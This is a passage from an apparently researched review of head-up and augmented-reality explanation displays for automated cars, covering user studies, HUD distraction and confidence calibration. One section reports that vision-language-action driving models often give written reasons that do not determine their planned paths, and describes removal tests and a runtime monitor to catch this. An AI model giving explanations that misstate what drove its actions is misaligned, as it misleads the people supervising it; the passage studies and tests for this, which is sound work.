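Some of the questions also favoured the full display. For one, participants had to say from which directions other cars were entering a junction, which the red arrows showed. The researchers tried to avoid questions that nobody could answer without the display, but in fog the group without arrows must often have been close to guessing. When participants had to mark threats, they were rewarded for correct marks and not penalised for wrong ones, so being prompted to mark more places could only help their scores.

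The self-ratings can't resolve this because, as Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge, the display may have led people to overestimate their awareness. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the car's actions rose from 4.5 to 5.5 out of 7 in clear weather and from 3.8 to 5.6 in fog. Self-rated awareness correlated moderately with the probe scores across the experiment (0.45), but the correlation was generally weak when the full display was on.

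The test conditions also favored the display. The researchers designed it for a highly reliable car that needs no help from its occupant, and the simulation could place an outline correctly however thick the fog was. A real camera might fail to detect the pedestrian at the same moment the supervisor loses sight of them. Because the full display added purpose, performance and process information at once, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from explaining the decision.

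### Highlighting with deliberate failures

What people make of highlighting that sometimes fails was the subject of a smaller experiment. Dikmen (2017), in *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles*, showed 20 people three-minute films of motorway driving and asked them to imagine that the car was driving itself. They could play a word-search game on a tablet during the drive, or put their hands on the steering wheel to take over. Graphics added to the films simulated three levels of augmented-reality display:

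- Basic marked only vehicles ahead in the same lane, with a yellow line.
- Advanced also marked vehicles in other lanes in blue.
- Advanced+ also showed enlarged images of road signs.

Each person saw every level twice, once working properly and once with a failure, and also watched a film with no highlighting. In a failure, the mark on the vehicle ahead was missing for about 20 seconds on average, as if the car had not detected that vehicle. The car still drove safely.

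Highlighting raised people's ratings of how well they understood the automated system (p = 0.002). Advanced and Advanced+ scored higher than Basic and no highlighting. Marking only the vehicle ahead was apparently not enough to give people a sense of how the system worked, perhaps because adaptive cruise control already follows the car in front.

Dikmen found no matching gain in situation awareness, measured with the SART questionnaire (p = 0.64). Workload did not change either (p = 0.69) and was low throughout, at 21 to 24 out of 100. These results offer limited reassurance because the drives were short and uneventful, which left little for a display to improve. Participants found about 5.7 words in the game without highlighting and nearly 7 with it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.56) but is still worth checking in a larger study, since it could mean that highlighting encourages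 people to look away.

When the highlighting worked, trust was significantly higher with Advanced+ than with no highlighting (p = 0.01). The driving was no better in those films, so the higher trust alone does not show better calibration. Dikmen's claim that people adjusted their trust more appropriately depends on the results when the highlighting failed. Average wariness of the system rose from 2.54 to 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 5 when a mark was missing (p = 0.036). Suspicion of the system's actions also rose, but not quite significantly (p = 0.055), and the overall trust score did not change significantly (p = 0.08).

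The shift is in the right direction, since a supervisor should be more wary of a car that has lost track of the vehicle in front. But only one of the six items shifted significantly, by a fifth of a point, which is weak evidence that trust was better adjusted. People rarely took over during the films, so there is almost no evidence about reliance. Dikmen reports no major safety benefit.

The reaction may have been small partly because the only sign of trouble was a missing mark. In the IIHS videos of a production display, most people also missed states that the display signalled by leaving something out. A missing mark would be especially easy to overlook for someone looking at a word search.

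Thirteen of the 20 participants preferred Advanced+, although they also rated it as the most distracting. Road signs are a doubtful addition to a process display. A sign for a service area doesn't affect the car's decision to stay in its lane, so enlarging it may make the display more useful for the journey without explaining the car's driving decisions.

### Detection, prediction and the planned path compared

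The Munich experiment mixed several kinds of information, and Dikmen varied only the amount of highlighting. The 2022 study by Colley and colleagues separated detection, prediction and the car's planned path, using the 2 × 2 × 2 design described earlier. Online, 216 people in the United States, with an average age of 26, each watched one of eight versions of a film of a ride through a busy German city centre.

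Real image-recognition software produced the coloured shapes over people, vehicles and signs, and other software predicted whether pedestrians would cross. The researchers left the software's errors in, but drew the paths by hand because no purely camera-based method was available to predict them.

The predictions had the clearest effects, and most were unwelcome. Each row below compares everyone who saw the predictions with everyone who did not.

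| Rating | Predictions hidden | Predictions shown | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (1–20) | 9.9 | 12.4 | 0.001 |
| Too many graphics (1–7) | 2.5 | 4.2 | < 0.001 |
| Car recognises all pedestrians (1–7) | 5.7 | 4.5 | < 0.001 |
| Car recognises all vehicles (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.0 | < 0.001 |

Showing the planned path lowered trust from 3.5 to 3.1 out of 5 (p = 0.001). Detection had no significant main effect on trust or workload. None of the three layers significantly changed how understandable people found the system, which the study measured with statements such as "I was able to understand why things happened."

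Colley and colleagues suggest that the predictions made viewers compare their own guesses about each pedestrian with the software's. That takes effort, and a viewer who catches a mistake may doubt the rest of the system. Consistent with this, people who saw the predictions rated the car's ability to recognise pedestrians lower, even though the film and the driving were the same.

The researchers interpret the lower ratings as a correction of overtrust. They may be right, because the graphics revealed real errors that viewers of the plain film could not have known about. But the study did not compare trust with what the car could do, so viewers may instead have ended up trusting the car too little.

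Showing the path without detection made the reasons for the car's behaviour seem less clear, while showing both made them seem clearer (p = 0.023 for the interaction). This would be useful to designers if it held up, and it makes sense, because a bend in the path looks arbitrary unless the display also marks what the car is avoiding, such as a cyclist. The understanding part of the SART questionnaire showed a similar pattern (p = 0.046), but the paper contradicts itself there by first stating that no such effect was significant.

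Both p-values are weak support because the study tested roughly 30 ratings for seven effects each. Even if the displays made no difference, about ten results would fall below 0.05 by chance. The results for clutter and pedestrian recognition are much too strong to dismiss in this way, but the interactions could be due to chance.

Colley and colleagues nevertheless recommend showing all three layers and letting users switch them off, because they found no significant harm from additional information. Their own results for workload and trust make that hard to accept, at least for the predictions as they displayed them.

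### When the predictions come from the car itself

Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) got more favourable results in a follow-up, *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*. They first used a simulation with 280 people to find the best way to draw an uncertain path. They varied the path's colour, transparency and shape, and found that colour conveyed uncertainty best. The shape was a single line, a double line as wide as the vehicle, or a cone that widened with distance.

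They then showed 238 people a film of a real drive in a prototype vehicle. Working software predicted the paths of other vehicles and planned the prototype's own. This time, showing the planned path raised trust, and showing the predicted paths of other vehicles made people feel safer.

The reversal in the results for the planned path makes it hard to draw a simple rule. One possible reason is that the 2023 paths came from working software, whereas the earlier ones were drawn by hand and may have matched the driving less well. The 2022 display also put predictions above the heads of pedestrians, whose intentions are hard to judge, while the later study concentrated on vehicles, whose paths are limited by the road. The two studies differed in too many ways to identify the cause, but the quality of the predictions probably matters at least as much as whether they are shown.

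Drawing style seems to matter as well. The 2023 paper cites an earlier virtual-reality experiment in which symbols for pedestrians' intentions caused less mental workload on the windscreen than on a tablet. Yet advanced graphics may not be essential, as the later papers cite Colley and Krauß's (2021) comparison of ways to show critical situations as evidence that today's HUDs can provide suitable information. A plain symbol on an ordinary HUD may therefore be a reasonable start for showing a pedestrian between vans.

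### How specific the reason should be

Koo and colleagues gave the same reason, "Obstacle ahead", for both debris and jaywalkers. A more specific message, such as "Pedestrian between the vans on the right", would help a supervisor more because she would know what to look for and where. In the small takeover experiment by Rezvani and colleagues, a sign for the specific hazard did better than a general one.

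But a specific reason can be wrong in more ways. If the software mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, "obstacle" is still true but "pedestrian" is false. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) examines this problem by varying how specific the explanations are and how accurately the vehicle perceives its surroundings. A designer could have the display show "pedestrian" when the software has classified the object confidently and "something between the vans" when it has not. Changing the wording cannot ensure, however, that the stated reason is the one that really determined the manoeuvre.

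People may also want more than a reason for what the car did. The 2023 paper cites a think-aloud study in which 26 people considered unexpected driving behaviour. Their concerns included why the car had acted, what it was capable of and what it would do next. A puzzling stop can therefore raise questions about process, performance and purpose at once.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have done more to extend these displays to longer use and other groups of people than to isolate the value of each layer. In their three-day study in 2025, Jansen and colleagues displayed detections and predictions together, so the rise in trust cannot be credited to either one alone. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) covers passengers who may get no use from an outline on the windscreen. An explanation for them has to say in words what the outline's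 position shows, such as which side of the road a pedestrian is on.

### Which layer to build first

Detection has the best evidence of the three layers. The Munich display relied heavily on marking relevant objects and produced the only gain in tested awareness among these experiments. In the 2022 comparison, detection was also the layer that did not significantly increase workload or reduce trust. That paper cites an earlier study in which coloured shapes over detected objects raised self-rated situation awareness without raising trust, which is better for a supervisor than more trust without more awareness. Dikmen's participants felt they understood more and also trusted the car more.

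In Munich, mainly awareness of the street improved, and trust rose with it. Dikmen's participants reported more trust but no more awareness. None of the experiments showed with factual questions that highlighting alone helps people understand why a car chose its manoeuvre. The evidence for stating the reason is even less direct, since it depends on a spoken message, drivers' opinions of the car and one measure of steering. Predictions have had the most mixed results and need the most accurate software.

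A fair test would show one group an outline around the half-hidden pedestrian and another group the same outline with "slowing for pedestrian" beside it, then ask both whether the car would speed up again if the pedestrian walked away. Until this is tested, the safest choice is probably to outline only the person affecting the car's speed. However, a driver supervising a Level 2 system would then be unable to tell whether the car has judged an unmarked pedestrian irrelevant or failed to detect them.

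## Checking that the display tells the truth about the system

A supervisor who sees an outline around the half-hidden pedestrian will assume that the software has detected her and that the car is slowing because of her. In many of the experiments described so far, researchers could match the graphics to the driving because they had scripted both. On the road, the display has to get this information from the driving software, and some driving software does not contain it in a form that can be drawn.

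### Where the content comes from

In a modular driving system, detection (also called perception), prediction and planning are separate programs, and each passes its results to the next. On the street of vans, a designer can draw the outline, the "may cross" symbol and the target speed directly from those results.

Showing why the car is slowing takes more work, because the planner has to record what limited the speed. Suppose it calculates a safe speed for each constraint and drives at the lowest: 50 km/h for the speed limit, 48 for the car ahead and 25 for the pedestrian. If it stores which constraint gave the lowest speed, the display can copy that record and show "slowing for pedestrian". A planner that combines every consideration into one score has no such record to copy.

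An end-to-end system is a single network that learns to turn camera images into steering or a planned path. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, point out that such networks work with internal numbers and have no explicit reasoning that a person could read. This matters more each year because the industry is moving from modular systems to end-to-end ones, according to Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) in *Drive the Thoughts*. A designer can train the network to output detected objects as well, but an outline drawn around a pedestrian from that output shows only that the network can detect her, and the part that sets the speed may not use that detection.

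Some newer networks, called vision-language-action models, also write text. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, for example, produces a short explanation and a planned path for the next 6.4 seconds. A head-up display could easily show this text, but *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, warns that the path may not depend on it. Some models produce the text and the path separately from the same visual information, partly because writing the reasoning first is too slow for real-time driving. Others use the text in planning, but can learn to plan without it because going straight from image to path is easier.

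### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful if it gives what determined the system's output, and merely plausible if it gives a reason that a sensible driver might have had. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. Training a model to write explanations could make it drive better even if the explanations are wrong about how it chose its path.

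A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the street. If the software mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and brakes, "slowing for pedestrian" is a faithful account of a mistaken decision. The message is still useful because the supervisor can see that nobody is there and conclude that the car has made an error. If the car is slowing because it has lost the lane markings, the same message is unfaithful even if a pedestrian is standing there, and it could keep the supervisor from getting ready to steer.

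### Removing the reason and rerunning the scene

Nobody can check faithfulness by looking at the display and the road, because both may look right. A tester can check it by changing the supposed cause:

1. Record the camera images, the car's speed and route, the planned path and the reason on the display.
2. Rerun the unchanged scene several times to see how much the plan varies anyway.
3. Remove the object that the display names from every image, along with its shadow and reflections, and change nothing else.
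4. Rerun the software and compare the new plan and the new message with the originals.
5. As a control, remove a similar object that the display does not name.
6. Repeat this in many scenes and count how often the plan changes as the stated reason implies.

In the invented example below, two cars on the street of vans both display "slowing for pedestrian". The figures are their target speeds.

| Scene given to the software | Car A | Car B |
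|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, five runs | 24–26 km/h | 24–26 km/h |
| Pedestrian removed | 44 km/h | 26 km/h |
| Litter bin removed | 25 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Vans removed, pedestrian left in place | 27 km/h | 43 km/h |

Car A passes because its plan changes when the pedestrian disappears but not when the bin does. Car B fails because it is slowing for the vans. Its display looks correct on this street, but a supervisor who believed it would expect the car to slow for a pedestrian on an open road, where the car would actually continue at 43 km/h.

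A car can also have two reasons to slow, each sufficient on its own. If there is a red light just beyond the vans, the car may still slow when the pedestrian is removed, even though it would have slowed for her alone. The tester then has to remove the light as well and put each back separately. The car's recent movement can also mislead the tester. If the recording starts after the car has begun to brake, the software may just keep braking, so the rerun should start earlier.

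Editing the images well is hard. For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate three editing tools before choosing one. They discarded scenes in which traces remained, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. With a modular system, testers can avoid this problem by deleting the pedestrian from the perception results and rerunning the planner. This tests the link between detection and decision, but not the detection itself.

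### What tests of driving models have found

Song and colleagues trained their own models on about 50,000 driving samples, with and without written reasoning. In simulated drives, the model that wrote its reasoning scored 92.4, one that wrote none scored 92.6, and one that had neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.5. When the researchers replaced the decision in the written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the score was still 92.2. Removing the information about the car's speed, past movement and route lowered the score to 79.2. The models had apparently learned to extrapolate from how the car was already moving.

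These results are weaker evidence about harder driving. If a model can score 92.5 on the test without seeing the road, reasoning has little room to improve the score. The training text may also be part of the problem. Another AI model wrote it after seeing the path that the human driver took, so the driving models were learning to imitate after-the-fact explanations.

Manalu and colleagues tested four released models. They changed the decision in each model's text, such as from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. In the table below, I express the result as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking the cameras, for the three models they tested on the same set of real driving events.

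| Model | Decision in the text changed | Text deleted or replaced with filler | Path went to the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 1–10% | 17–26% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 2–15% | 1–7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 14–19% | 0–3% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text meant. The fourth model, ORION, showed the same pattern on another dataset. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to changes in meaning, but these changes moved its path at most a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

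A car's text can be accurate even if editing it has little effect on the driving. A speedometer reports speed without controlling it, and a car should ignore the sentence "the path is clear" when its cameras show a pedestrian. For a display, removing the object named in the text is a more relevant test. When Manalu and colleagues did this, the object consistently disappeared from the models' text, but the path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the text changed to a nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. The findings include examples of such mismatches but no rate, so it is hard to tell how common they are.

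The last column of the table shows the results of a simpler check of whether the text describes the path at all. The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. But the researchers judged direction by whether the path ended to the left or right, and a car on a right-hand bend can move slightly left within its lane and still end up to the right. The check may therefore underrate models that mostly describe small movements.

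Yu and colleagues had people compare 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations with the scenes and paths. They rejected 50 explanations as unreliable, 43 of them because they cited something the images did not support. Of the explanations that involved lane keeping, 61 of 75 were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 that involved lane changes. The path failed to match the text in 26 of the 100 reliable explanations, so only 74 of the 150 passed both checks. The researchers chose scenes to cover many different situations, so these results don't give an everyday failure rate. One person also did most of the labelling.

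Text can also match the car's path without being faithful to what caused it. *VLADriveBench* (2026) found that ORION's text agreed well with its actions but did not cause them, while Alpamayo 1.5's text agreed poorly but did influence them. A tester who only counted matches would wrongly pick ORION as the model whose reasoning matters. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) addresses another weakness of such counts by separating objects that cause the car's behaviour from those that are merely prominent. For example, a bus across the road may be the easiest thing to mention but have nothing to do with why the car is slowing.

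Training may make a model's stated reasons more faithful. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a model when its observations, reasons and actions were consistent with each other, and report 4 per cent better faithfulness than with the leading existing method. However, they still measured faithfulness by consistency, and they acknowledge that a model could write perfectly consistent reasons while choosing its path in some other way.

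### When 90 per cent should mean 90 per cent

Displayed confidence needs a separate check. It is calibrated if the system is correct in about 90 per cent of the moments when the display shows 90 per cent. The tester needs a definition of "correct" that can be applied, such as "there was a person inside the outline".

These invented counts are for 1,000 outlined pedestrians:

| Confidence shown | Outlines | Correct | Actually right |
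|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 104 | 52% |
| 70% | 300 | 186 | 62% |
| 90% | 500 | 390 | 78% |

The system is overconfident, mostly at the top of the scale, where a supervisor is most likely to trust it. Weighting each gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the outlines gives an average error of 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 12 = 8.8 percentage points. The simplest fix is to show 78 per cent whenever the software's figure is 90, then check the new figures on drives not used to make the correction.

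An overall figure can hide differences between conditions. Suppose 300 of the 500 outlines shown at 90 per cent were in clear weather, with 276 correct, and 200 were in rain, with 114 correct. The system was right 92 per cent of the time in clear weather but only 57 per cent in rain. Showing 78 per cent throughout would make the supervisor too wary in clear weather and too trusting in rain, so the correction has to depend on the weather.

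The tester should count encounters rather than video frames, because one pedestrian in view for ten seconds can supply a hundred frames that are nearly the same observation. The tester must also count the people whom the software missed, since they get no outline and so never enter the table. Calibration alone does not make a display useful. In this example, a display that always showed 68 per cent would be perfectly calibrated overall, but the supervisor could not use it to decide which outlines to doubt.

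A driving model's written explanations may offer another sign of its uncertainty. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, degraded Alpamayo-R1's camera images with noise, fog and extreme lighting in 1,996 scenarios. When the explanation changed, the planned path moved 5.3 times as far as when it stayed the same. A car could perhaps lower its displayed confidence when small changes to the image alter its explanation. The degraded images may have changed the explanation and the path independently, but that matters little if the changed explanation is used only as a warning. The designer would still have to check how often the car was right at each confidence level shown.

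### What wrong explanations do to passengers

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, a study that they presented at a conference in 2025, tested what happens when the explanation is wrong and the driving is sound. Online, 232 people in the United States, with an average age of 24, watched simulated drives lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Each person saw nine scenarios three times. The driving was identical each time, but the explanation, which appeared on the dashboard and which a voice read aloud, was different:

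- Accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- Wrong reason: the car was braking for a cyclist.
- Wrong action and reason: the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

In the terms used here, the second version has false process information, and the third has false purpose information as well.

| Outcome | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
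| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Satisfaction and confidence fell when the car announced the wrong action, and fell further if that action would have caused a crash. Every difference between conditions was significant (p < 0.001).

People may have been quite reasonable to lose confidence in driving that had not changed, although this surprised Kaufman and colleagues. A car that describes a pedestrian as a cyclist may have poor perception, and may have driven safely this time only by luck. This inference fails only if the explanation comes from separate software that has no part in the driving, and a passenger cannot know whether it does.

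The researchers advise designers to get the action right before the reason. Their averages don't clearly support this, since the wrong reason alone lowered all four measures more than adding the wrong action did. But they didn't test a condition in which only the action was wrong, and scores already lowered by the wrong reason had less room to fall when the wrong action was added.

Participants in the study said what they would do as passengers, not as supervisors. Seeing the same scene three times with different explanations probably also drew their attention to the errors. In traffic, people might miss some errors, as many seem to have missed the absent marks in Dikmen's films.

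### Is a false display worse than none?

Kaufman and colleagues conclude that carmakers should be confident that explanations are accurate before deploying them, or perhaps not deploy them at all. Their study had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. There is still a good argument that it can be. A supervisor who feels the car slow down without explanation has a reason to look around, and a clear but false message removes that reason.

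The errors in the experiment were also easier to notice, because anyone could see that the supposed cyclist was a pedestrian. If an explanation fits the scene but misstates the system's actual reason, people can't detect the error by looking. Kaufman and colleagues cite an experiment outside driving in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system. Errors that people miss would not lower their satisfaction or trust, so a carmaker that relied on customer ratings would not find them.

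One option is to show the outline and the target speed, which can come straight from the software's results, but leave out the sentence that links them. This removes one possible falsehood, but it also removes the information the supervisor most needs, and she will probably infer the link anyway.

The display could also show uncertainty. This works for detection if the confidence is calibrated, although uncertainty displays have had mixed effects on drivers. It works less well for the reasons the display gives for the car's actions. Even if removal tests supported "slowing for pedestrian" in 80 per cent of scenes, a supervisor could probably do little with that number while driving past the vans.

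Showing only what the carmaker can verify seems to me the best of the three options. A carmaker could run removal tests for each type of manoeuvre and display reasons only for the types that pass. Based on Yu and colleagues' figures, Alpamayo 1.5's explanations might be worth testing further for lane keeping, but not yet for lane changes.

The car can also check itself while driving. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that compares the text with the planned path, taking account of the lanes. On a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, it scored between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on which AI model judged the match. Many of its alarms are therefore false, but a mismatch is still a useful warning, because 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. When the check fails, the display should show plainly that no reason is available, rather than dropping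 the message.

Any such approval should lapse when the software changes, because an update can change whether the displayed reasons are true without changing how the display looks. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 share an architecture and differ only in their later training. Yet inserting a decision from another scene moved the path 2 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did in one model, and 14 per cent as much in the other.

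## How much to show, where and when

Even an accurate display can leave the supervisor worse off if it shows too much, because she has to look at it and through it at the same time. On the street of parked vans, the display could show a dozen people on the pavement, every van, two road signs, the planned path, the target speed and the car's confidence. The supervisor needs perhaps three of these, and the rest distract her from the street.

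### The case for a simple display

Graphics on a windscreen can hide what is behind them. A bright symbol one degree wide, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, covers half a metre of the scene at 30 metres, which is enough to hide a person standing between two vans. At 60 metres it covers a metre.

Designers can reduce the risk of hiding something on the road by placing fixed symbols low. If the supervisor's eyes are 1.2 metres above a flat road, the head of anyone taller than that appears above the horizon at every distance, so a symbol a few degrees below the horizon doesn't cover it. The same symbol could still cover a small child or a box on the road. An augmented-reality graphic has to appear wherever its object is, so designers can only make it hide less, by drawing a thin outline instead of a filled shape.

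Added elements also take attention, even when they hide nothing. Russell, Radlbeck and colleagues measured this on public roads for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *Head-Up Displays and Distraction Potential* (2023). Their 48 drivers, half aged 20 to 35 and half aged 50 to 65, manually drove a 2010 Buick around a 20-mile route once using the car's HUD, once using its instrument panel and once using a phone mounted on the windscreen. The HUD showed only speed, compass direction, gear and outside temperature. An experimenter asked for the speed or direction six times per lap.

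| Measure | HUD | Instrument panel | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle below the forward view | 4° | 29° | 14° |
| Time to answer a question | 2.19 s | 2.28 s | 2.25 s |
| Share of that time spent looking at the display | 30% | 42% | 42% |
| Share of time spent looking at the display when nobody asked anything | 11.0% | 5.8% | 7.8% |

Drivers answered questions equally fast with the HUD, the instrument panel and the phone, but they looked at the HUD for only about 0.65 seconds per question, compared with about 0.95 seconds for the other two. This shorter looking time is the main advantage of a HUD. Between questions, however, drivers spent nearly twice as much time looking at the HUD as at the instrument panel (p = 0.001). The difference between the HUD and the phone (p = 0.033) was not significant at the study's threshold of 0.025.

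These figures are shares of time, so drivers may have glanced at the HUD more often, for longer, or both, although Russell and colleagues conclude that drivers were more likely to glance at it. Drivers spent about three more seconds per minute looking at the HUD, while each question saved about 0.3 seconds. A driver would therefore have to look something up more than roughly ten times a minute for the HUD to reduce her total time looking at displays.

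Glancing at a HUD probably interferes less with watching the road than glancing at the instrument panel for the same time, because the road stays closer to the centre of the driver's view. The HUD may also have been new to the drivers, so its appeal could fade. But it showed four plain facts, none about hazards, and drivers might look far more at a windscreen full of moving outlines.

### Looking at the road without seeing it

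The same drivers then followed a pickup truck at 40 mph on a closed track, about two seconds behind it. The experimenter asked 36 of them, 12 with each display, to read the display silently and report its eighth character. While they were counting, the truck dropped a small cardboard box on the road. The remaining 12 drivers had no task.

Eleven of the 12 drivers without a task released the accelerator or steered around the box. Five of the 12 reading the HUD did so, as did five reading the instrument panel and three of the 12 reading the phone. (The study's results list five HUD users as reacting, but its conclusion lists five as failing to notice the box.) Having a task made a significant difference (p < 0.001), but the type of display did not. The experiment shows that putting information close to the road gives little protection to a driver absorbed in reading it. The groups were too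 small to show that the three displays are equally bad, since the true reaction rate for HUD readers could be anywhere from about 15 to 72 per cent.

A driver reading a HUD can point her eyes at the road without attending to it, which researchers call cognitive capture. Neisser and Becklen showed in 1975 that people find it hard to follow two scenes laid over each other, as a HUD requires. In one Buick, the HUD also appeared to float 2.5 metres from the driver, so her eyes had to refocus to see the road clearly. Gish and Staplin, reviewing the early research in 1995, added that switching attention from the HUD to the road may take longer than switching the other way. A driver who looks down at a dashboard knows she has stopped watching the road and has a reason to look up again, but a driver reading a HUD may feel that she is already watching it.

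The timing of the test suggests how this leads to missed hazards. At a two-second gap, a car reaches a box about two seconds after it falls onto the road. HUD readers took 2.26 seconds on average to look up from the display. Eleven of them looked up at the road, and at least six of those didn't react. Some probably looked up too late, and others may have judged the box harmless.

Counting characters is a deliberately extreme task that would not appear on a real display. But a supervisor reading a sentence such as "Slowing for pedestrian between the vans on the right" could also miss a cyclist coming out of a driveway. A symbol or outline that she can recognise at a glance should reduce this risk.

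### The case for a fuller display

An element is worth showing if it saves more attention than it takes, for example because it replaces a look at the dashboard or a search of the pavement. *Design of head-up display interfaces for automated vehicles* (Stojmenova Pečečnik, Tomažič and Sodnik, 2023) cites two experiments with augmented-reality HUDs. In a 2020 experiment by Karatas and colleagues, people recognised a danger sooner when an augmented-reality HUD highlighted it than when a fixed HUD showed it. In a 2019 experiment by Feierle and colleagues, drivers with an augmented-reality HUD kept their eyes on the road for longer, although most said that it gave them more details to remember.

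Leaving information out also has a cost, since the supervisor can't tell whether the software has dismissed an unmarked pedestrian or missed her.

The most systematic support comes from research outside driving. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments in which participants chose between uncrewed vehicles with the help of a program's recommendation. Participants who saw how the program had reached its recommendation made more accurate decisions than those who saw only its priorities. They also decided faster and reported less workload, so showing more information does not always increase effort.

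However, the gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting good advice more often. Students with the fuller information were no better at rejecting bad advice and became more inclined to agree with the program. A supervisor with a similar display might override fewer justified slowdowns without catching more of the mistaken ones. She would also have only a second or two to decide, whereas the students had up to half a minute and no road to watch.

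### When a HUD lowered awareness

Currano, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Little Road Driving HUD*, tested whether an augmented-reality HUD should reveal everything the car has understood about its surroundings. In their online study, 298 people watched two driving scenes under one of three conditions:

- no HUD;
- a minimal HUD with cues to pedestrians, signs and other critical objects;
- a fuller HUD that also included navigation and the state of the vehicle.

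Situation awareness was lower in the more complex driving context and, to the researchers' surprise, lower with a HUD than without one. The complexity of the HUD also had a significant effect, which depended on the scene and the participant's driving style. Stojmenova Pečečnik and colleagues, who summarise the study, note that a busy scene may harm awareness more than a busy HUD does. The study used only two scenes, so it is hard to separate the effect of scene complexity from the effects of other differences between them.

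These results conflict with those of Lindemann and colleagues in Munich, whose full display raised probe scores in both clear weather and fog, although some of the questions favoured that display. In a clear video, a frame around a pedestrian who is already visible may add little, and it can still draw the viewer's eyes away from everything else. This may explain part of the conflict, but the two studies also used different tests and settings.

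Currano and colleagues also explored measuring complexity by the number of items, categories of items and lit pixels. A display can be high on one count and low on another. Twelve identical outlines are twelve items in one category, while an arrow, a gauge, a speed and a sentence are four items in four categories. Replacing filled shapes with outlines reduces the lit area without removing any items. A designer who wants a simpler display therefore has to decide whether the problem is finding items, interpreting them or seeing the road behind them, since each requires a different change.

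### What helped and what drivers wanted

Stojmenova Pečečnik and colleagues varied the amount of information and the size of the HUD separately. Thirty drivers with an average age of 37 took four 13-kilometre drives in a simulated Level 3 car. About half of each drive was automated, and the drivers played a number game on a phone during those stretches. The researchers concentrated on the manual stretches.

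The small HUD showed everything in a fixed area above the steering wheel. The large one also drew green boxes around road signs and overlaid the route on the road. Each came in two versions. The minimal version showed the automation level, the available assistance functions, directions and nearby signs. The full version added the car's speed, a permanent speed limit, a speeding warning and the gap to the car ahead.

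| Measure | Small, minimal | Small, full | Large, minimal | Large, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed after leaving a 30 km/h zone (limit 50) | 52.1 km/h | 48.7 km/h | 51.6 km/h | 49.6 km/h |
| Drivers who missed the final destination | 12 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Collisions after a takeover | 7 | 9 | 12 | 6 |

HUD size made no significant difference to driving. The researchers suggest that a small HUD may be the better choice because augmented reality is harder to make reliable. That is sensible for road signs and directions, but the experiment did not test the most promising use of the whole windscreen, which is outlining pedestrians and other hazards. It also ran in controlled light and showed the graphics on the same screen as the road ahead, so drivers did not have to refocus between the two.

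The amount of information mattered more. With the full versions, drivers kept below the limit after the 30 km/h zone (p < 0.05 for both sizes). The only sign there announced the end of earlier restrictions, so a driver had to know that the limit was now 50. The researchers therefore treat the lower speeds as evidence of better awareness at the highest level, projection. But the full display showed the number 50, so a driver could obey the limit without understanding the sign. The gap display had no detectable benefit, because with every version drivers followed too closely for less than 1 per cent of the time.

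The results for the destination are harder to explain, because the minimal and full versions gave identical directions. The difference was significant for the small HUD (p = 0.029) but not for the large one. The researchers suggest that drivers with the full version could pay more attention to the route because they no longer had to check their speed on the dashboard. The study's measure of mental effort does not fit this explanation well. Pupils tend to widen with effort, and drivers' pupils were wider with the full small HUD than with the minimal one (p = 0.025). The large HUD showed the same tendency (p = 0.089).

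Drivers most wanted to see their speed, the speed limit, directions, and warnings about speeding or a dangerously short gap. They gave the lowest ratings to the ordinary gap to the car ahead, the automation level, the status of assistance functions and the road signs. They also found the full version more usable than the minimal one when the HUD was large (p = 0.019).

Stojmenova Pečečnik and colleagues conclude that drivers want both basic facts and information that supports understanding and prediction, and that designers should prioritise the second kind. The results only partly support this, since the speed and the limit are basic facts and probably kept drivers below 50. The low rating for the automation level is a greater concern. The automation level indicates whether the driver or the car is driving, and road studies have found drivers who were wrong about this. All four HUDs included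 it, so the experiment can't show what would happen without it, but a designer who used these ratings to decide what to cut would remove it early.

*Personalizing Content Presentation on Large 3D Head-Up Displays* (2019) found a similar gap when it studied layouts. Its participants responded better to one layout for everyone than to personalised ones, although the common layout still needed changes to suit their preferences.

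### Showing less by showing it for less time

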